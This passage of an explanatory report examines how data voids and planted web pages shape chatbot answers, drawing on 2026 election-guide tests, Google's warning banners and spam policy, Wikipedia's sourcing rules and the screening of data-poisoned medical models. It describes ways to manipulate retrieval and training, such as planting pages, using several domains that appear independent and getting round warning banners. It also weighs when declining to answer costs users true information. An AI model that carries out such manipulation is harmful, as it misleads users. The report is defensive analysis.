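The Post and the data firm Promptwatch asked chatbots from six companies for a voter's guide to the November 2026 elections at one address in each of about 3,100 US counties. The guide had to list every race and what the candidates said about the biggest issues. ChatGPT often cited two other small sites that rely on AI, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote.

Thin coverage probably explains part of Ezrick's success. Journalists write little about most candidates for local office, and NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who turned to chatbots for such races. Even in a US Senate race, ChatGPT told a West Virginia voter who asked about immigration that it had found less detailed material from the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, than from Senator Shelley Moore Capito.

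Pages that compiled the information may have been scarcer than the information itself. Election offices publish lists of candidates, and candidates describe their policies on their own websites, but few pages combine the two for every race in the country. If a user asked a chatbot for a complete guide, one page on the Ballot Brief would match the question better than a dozen separate pages.

Yet the chatbots answered the same question differently when the same pages were on the web. Copilot cited the Ballot Brief more than three times as often as ChatGPT did, while Claude at first relied on established guides from nonprofits. A scarcity of sources cannot explain these differences alone, so they must have depended partly on how each company's system searches for and selects pages.

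ChatGPT also lacked access to one of the best sources, Ballotpedia, an established encyclopedia of American politics with about 90 people working on it. Ballotpedia had been blocking ChatGPT by mistake because of faulty security settings. This left ChatGPT with something like a data void on topics that Ballotpedia had covered well.

The Ballot Brief was ChatGPT's most-cited source in September. After the Post shared its results with OpenAI, the site's share fell to 4% in a second round of tests. OpenAI told the newspaper that it acts on problems when people report them, but Ballotpedia had removed its block at about the same time, so the return of a better source may have contributed to the fall. Meanwhile, Claude had begun to link to the Ballot Brief frequently.

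The links show that ChatGPT was using search. The sudden fall supports this, because OpenAI could not have trained and released a new model within about a week, but it could have changed which pages ChatGPT was allowed to use.

The Post asked for a single guide to all the races, so a citation could have supported an entry on the Senate race or one on a county office. To find out how much thin coverage mattered, someone would have to ask about each race separately and compare the results for the two.

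### Frequent citation and false answers

The 75% figure counts answers that cited the Ballot Brief, whether or not they were wrong. Duncan and Schaul found numerous mistakes on the site, about members of Congress and other candidates for national office as well as obscure people. It merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the error about Husted, but the Post did not publish how often chatbots copied the site's mistakes.

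*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Post's companion article, measured errors directly. It found that 48% of the guides did not name a congressional district for the voter. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, which is about 11% of all the guides. In one case, ChatGPT took the wrong district for Burke County, Georgia, from a small test site with AI-generated content. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the page.

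In these tests, relying on small sites was not associated with a high error rate. Claude initially preferred established guides, yet it gave the wrong district for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT used AI-built sites heavily but was among the chatbots that were wrong least often, mainly because it usually named no district.

Chatbots also make mistakes where good official sources exist. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for ISD, tested six models on voting rules in ten states. The models mostly cited government sources, yet 12% of their answers in English were outdated or inaccurate. The mix of sources was not clearly related to accuracy. The researchers chose states with recent or disputed rule changes, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere.

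Another study found that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used a developer interface for part of the work. The researchers said they found comparable results on the ordinary website.

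A site that chatbots cite constantly can affect voters even when everything on it is true, because its owner decides which issues to list, which votes to mention and how much to include about each candidate. On the Ballot Brief, some members of Congress had detailed profiles, while others had sparse ones without their voting records. A voter comparing a detailed profile with a sparse one might conclude that the second politician had done less.

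## Defences, and what they cost on topics with few honest sources

ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief far less often after the Post showed its results to OpenAI, but newspapers cannot check every obscure topic. Search companies, encyclopedia editors and model developers need defences that work before anyone has drawn attention to a topic. Many of these defences compare sources, which is difficult when a topic has only one.

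### Warning banners

Google began showing its low-quality banner in 2022. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* tested 1.4 million queries from search links shared on social media, running them on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% of the queries brought up a banner, nearly always the one for low relevance. The low-quality banner appeared for 301 queries (0.021%) in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third.

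Google told Platformer that after an improvement to its ranking, the banner had become extremely rare and had a high rate of false positives. The study supports only part of this explanation. The researchers scored each page of results from 0 to 1 by averaging existing quality ratings for the websites listed. Queries that had brought up the banner in both earlier rounds averaged 0.627 in March and 0.619 in September, so their results had not improved. But only 18% of the pages with a banner in the first round scored 0.5 or lower, so Google may have been right about the false positives. The banner was also missing from more than 99% of the pages that scored that low. These ratings are crude because they apply to whole websites, so an accurate page on an unreliable site still gets a low rating.

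The banner also appeared inconsistently. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries 73 times, usually about four hours apart. The banner appeared every time for 40 queries, never for 166 and sometimes for 90. The other five returned no results. No two consecutive rounds produced the banner for exactly the same queries.

Manipulators could easily avoid the warning banner. Platformer reports that adding quotation marks or a single letter to a query was typically enough. The banner also never appeared when a query restricted the results to one website. For example, anyone who followed a shared link to the query "covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com" saw no warning, even though every result came from a site with a quality score of zero.

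As an alternative to the banner, Google pointed Platformer to a menu beside each result that shows information about the website, some of it from Wikipedia. The menu may contain little about an obscure site that no one has written about. boyd asked whether dropping the banner amounted to telling manipulators "game on".

The researchers also trained a small neural network to predict the banner from the connections between queries and the websites in their results. It flagged 29 to 58 times as many pages for a warning as Google had. A chatbot's developer could run a similar program on retrieved pages before the model writes its answer. But the network was trained on Google's erratic banners, and it would probably have little data on a new website that had rarely appeared in search results.

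### Filling a void before someone else does

Publishing good pages in advance removes the void. This suits topics that people can foresee. Hospitals, for example, could have written about the vitamin K injection for newborns before anti-vaccination groups did. The pages have to use the words people search with, or a parent who knows the injection by another name may not find them. As with planted pages, influencing a model through training would probably take many more pages than influencing it through web search.

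Nobody can publish in advance about a name that does not exist yet. The seller of Ulvexa can quickly invent another supplement, and the organisers of an air show would not think to deny that small aircraft are always red. Writing about an obscure claim also draws attention to it, as coverage of "crisis actors" did. Before health agencies answer a rumour, they therefore have to guess whether it will spread anyway.

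### Google's spam policy

Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam rules also cover AI answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The policy's opening definition used to mention only attempts to rank content highly, as Schwartz shows in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, but Google has added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The change introduced no new rules. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates* (2026), the company made it to clarify that the policies apply to all of Google Search.

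Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Several of the practices it forbids are useful for exploiting voids:

- republishing other sites' material without adding anything, as the Pravda network does
- setting up several sites to hide the fact that somebody is mass-producing pages
- buying an expired domain to exploit its standing, for example by selling medical products on a former medical charity's site

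These rules are mostly aimed at mass-produced or disguised content, whereas a data-void exploit may need only one ordinary page. Google would also have to judge why somebody wrote that page. Germain announced that his hot-dog article was an experiment, but a seller's page about Ulvexa looks like any other product page. Even if Google removes a page, other companies' search services may still return it, and it may end up in a training corpus.

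Outside observers doubt that the clarification will change much. India TV, summarising a BBC investigation, reports that manipulators respond to better filters by moving to social media, influencers and video. Lily Ray, an SEO consultant quoted in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), advised people to assume they are "being manipulated" until better systems exist.

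Strict enforcement could also hurt honest publishers. Google counts large numbers of automatically translated pages as abuse if they provide little value. A volunteer who machine-translates a health agency's advice into a language with hardly any medical websites may be helping readers a great deal, but a reviewer who cannot read the language would have trouble telling the volunteer from a spammer.

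### Wikipedia's rules

English Wikipedia tries to exclude thinly sourced subjects. Under its "notability" guideline, a subject should normally have an article only if reliable, independent sources have covered it in some depth, and editors generally expect more than one such source. Ulvexa should therefore have no article if every page about it comes from its seller.

The guideline only covers which subjects get articles, so a manipulator can still add a false claim to an article on a subject that qualifies. Somebody also has to check that the sources are genuine and support the claims they are cited for, and for years nobody did this with Zhemao's articles.

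The guideline has also kept out subjects that deserved an article. In May 2018 a volunteer rejected a draft about the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland because it did not cite enough independent writing about her to show that she was notable. Her work had been important for decades, and she won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics that October. A chatbot with a similar rule would have had to tell a user in September 2018 that it could not say much about her.

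Another safeguard is to hold an edit back until an experienced editor approves it. English Wikipedia does this on selected articles and German Wikipedia on nearly all of them. This guarantees that somebody looks at each edit, which helps an article with only three watchers. But a reviewer looking for vandalism may well approve a plausible false sentence about medieval Russia if it has a footnote. Small editions also have few reviewers, and if a group has captured the edition, its members may be the reviewers.

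Outsiders then have to step in, as stewards did when they deleted 235 articles about David Woodard. Croatian editors appealed for years before they got help. Stewards can see from the records who blocked whom, but they need to know the language and the history to judge whether an article about a concentration camp is fair.

The sourcing rule is the easiest of these safeguards to apply to chatbots. A search system could require several independent pages before the model states a claim. Human review is less practical while a user waits for an answer, but developers could delay adding new text to a training corpus, as Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia's snapshots.

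### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

People cannot check an entire training corpus by hand. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, calls screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive. Testing the finished model may also miss misinformation in its training data. Models that Alber and colleagues trained on medical misinformation did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

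Alber and colleagues therefore screened the models' answers instead of the training text. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) explains that they compared the answers with biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of medical concepts and the relations between them, such as which drugs treat which diseases. If a model writes that Ulvexa cures asthma, software can check the graph for a "treats" link between the two.

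NYU Langone, where the research team works, reports that the method ran in almost real time and caught 91.9% of the malicious content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, so about four in five of the items the method flagged were harmful.

The precision would be lower if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. In a batch with 100 harmful answers, the software would catch 92 and, at this precision, also flag about 21 harmless ones. In a batch with as many harmless answers but only ten harmful ones, it would catch nine and still flag about 21 harmless ones, so only 30% of the flagged answers would be harmful.

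Rare subjects are harder because a knowledge graph has gaps too. Suppose only one doctor has reported that a certain drug helps patients with a very rare disease, and the graph omits her report. Software that flags every claim missing from the graph would flag hers. If it flags only claims that contradict the graph, hers is not flagged, but neither is the claim that Ulvexa cures asthma, since the graph contains nothing about Ulvexa.

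The graph itself can also be wrong. Researchers build medical knowledge graphs from published papers, and in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether somebody could corrupt these graphs using a language model. Bixonimania shows how this might happen, since a peer-reviewed journal described the invented illness as real. Software that automatically added new papers to a graph could have added bixonimania and then confirmed a chatbot's false statements about it.

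The method also works only if somebody has organised the field's knowledge in this form. Medicine has such databases, but nobody is likely to build one that records who founded Harrold-Oklaunion.

### Limits on each topic

A developer who caps shares topic by topic, rather than over the whole corpus, has to know how much other people have written. Suppose they wrote *h* documents on a topic and no contributor may supply more than a fraction *c* of the total. The developer can then accept at most

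*m* = *ch*/(1 − *c*)

documents from any one contributor. In the earlier example, two honest documents named the town's founder and a manipulator had planted 60 that named somebody else. With a cap of one half, the developer would keep two of the 60.

The model would then be trained on four documents about the founder, two for each version. In several of the experiments on learning facts, models needed at least ten exposures, and often many more. Under the cap, the model would therefore probably learn neither the lie nor the truth. That is an improvement if the model says it does not know, but it may guess instead. If nobody else has written on the topic, *h* and *m* are both zero, so the cap excludes a lone honest author completely.

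Developers would also have to know who wrote each page. They can see a page's domain, but 60 pages on 60 domains look like the work of 60 contributors even if one contributor wrote them all.

A limit of this kind may be easier to apply to web search, because the user's question defines the topic. The system only has to check whether the pages behind one answer come from the same source, and doesn't have to divide the whole web into subjects in advance.

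### Several sites with one owner

Requiring several sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose a claim about the town's founder is as likely to be true as false, and a page on the subject has an 80% chance of making the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. One page that makes the claim raises the odds that it is true to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three independent pages raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98%.

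If one person runs all three sites, the second and third add no evidence, and the correct figure is still 80%. A chatbot that treated them as independent would be far too confident. Even a small chance of a common owner matters. If there is a 10% chance that the three sites belong to one person who put the same text on all of them, the odds are

(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8³) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³)

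which is about 20 to 1, less than a third of the odds for sites that are certain to be independent.

Copied text and shared registration details can reveal that several sites have the same owner. Manipulators can avoid leaving either clue by rewording the pages with a language model and registering each domain separately. Honest sites can also depend on one another without trying to hide it, as when ten newspapers print the same agency story.

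Guerra and colleagues point out that two common defences for systems that retrieve documents are weaker against data-void exploits. One filters out suspicious-looking pages, but the pages used in these exploits look ordinary. The other combines evidence from independent sources, which are scarce in a data void.

### Who loses under a two-source rule

Suppose 1,000 obscure questions each have only one source, and 950 of those sources are honest and 50 are planted. A chatbot that requires a second source before answering avoids 50 false answers but withholds 950 true ones. If half of the manipulators then set up a second site that passes as independent, the chatbot avoids only 25 false answers and still withholds 950 true ones. These numbers are made up, but manipulators can generally satisfy the rule more easily than honest authors can. A supplement seller can register another domain for a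 few dollars, while a local historian depends on someone else choosing to write about the same town.

The losses would be worst where people have the fewest alternatives. A patient with a very rare disease may depend on the one specialist who has published about it. Greenlandic speakers may have only one page in their language on a medical procedure, and a chatbot that rejected it would have to translate an English page, perhaps badly. A local newspaper may be the only outlet to have covered a council meeting.

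A two-source rule can also help a government that silences its critics. On LGBT subjects in Russia, for example, a chatbot that required two sources could repeat the official view and leave out the one writer who still disputed it.

Even a mild warning can do some harm. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* cites research in which warnings generally helped people judge low-quality or biased results, but also evidence that warning people about sources with unknown reputations may slightly reduce their trust in accurate ones. This could affect a local historian's website, whose reputation is unknown to nearly everyone who finds it.

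### Answering with a warning or declining

A chatbot that has found a single source can repeat its claim, repeat it with a warning, or decline to repeat it. The choice depends partly on what is at stake. Let *h* be the probability that the source is right, *b* the benefit to the user of a true answer and *k* the harm of a false one. Repeating the claim does more good than harm on average if *hb* is greater than (1 − *h*)*k*, which means

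*h* > *k*/(*b* + *k*)

Suppose a false answer about the founder of a town does as much harm as a true one does good. Answering then does more good than harm on average if the source is right more than half the time. If a false answer about a child's medicine does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good, the source has to be right more than 95% of the time.

A warning does not necessarily change this threshold. If it makes people half as likely to act on the answer whether it is true or false, it halves both *hb* and (1 − *h*)*k*, so the comparison stays the same. To lower the threshold, a warning has to put people off false answers more than true ones. A general reminder that chatbots make mistakes is unlikely to do that, and Guerra and colleagues cite studies in which people grew tired of generic warnings or were hardly influenced by them. A notice such as "The only page I found about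 Ulvexa belongs to the company that sells it" gives the parent a specific reason for doubt. A similar notice that a claim about a town comes from a historian who lives there might make a reader trust it more.

Chatbots seldom give such notices. Guerra and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the answers that drew on a planted page expressed any doubt about it. They want chatbots to flag thinly supported claims without dismissing legitimate material that few people have covered, and they think that telling the two apart may require human judgement.

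The best argument for answering with a warning is that most people with obscure questions have no better source. If a chatbot declines to answer, a user may search the web and find the same page without any warning. Declining also denies readers the chance to find an honest lone author or judge the evidence themselves. Google has taken a similar view of people who deliberately look for low-quality pages, saying that "it is of fundamental importance to respect their choices". This argument is weaker when somebody has tricked people into looking, as often happens in data-void exploits.

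The argument for declining to answer is that people seldom open a chatbot's links, so they may not notice how little evidence supports its answer. Someone who passes the answer on may also leave out its warning. When people quote chatbots' answers on other websites, later searches may find those pages and make the claim look independently supported. Even an answer full of caveats can help a supplement seller if it links to the seller's shop.

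A chatbot can discuss a claim without endorsing it. It can tell the parent that it found no independent evidence that Ulvexa is safe for children and that every page about it came from the seller. A mistake about who founded Harrold-Oklaunion would do little harm, so the chatbot can give the local historian's answer and name her as the only source.
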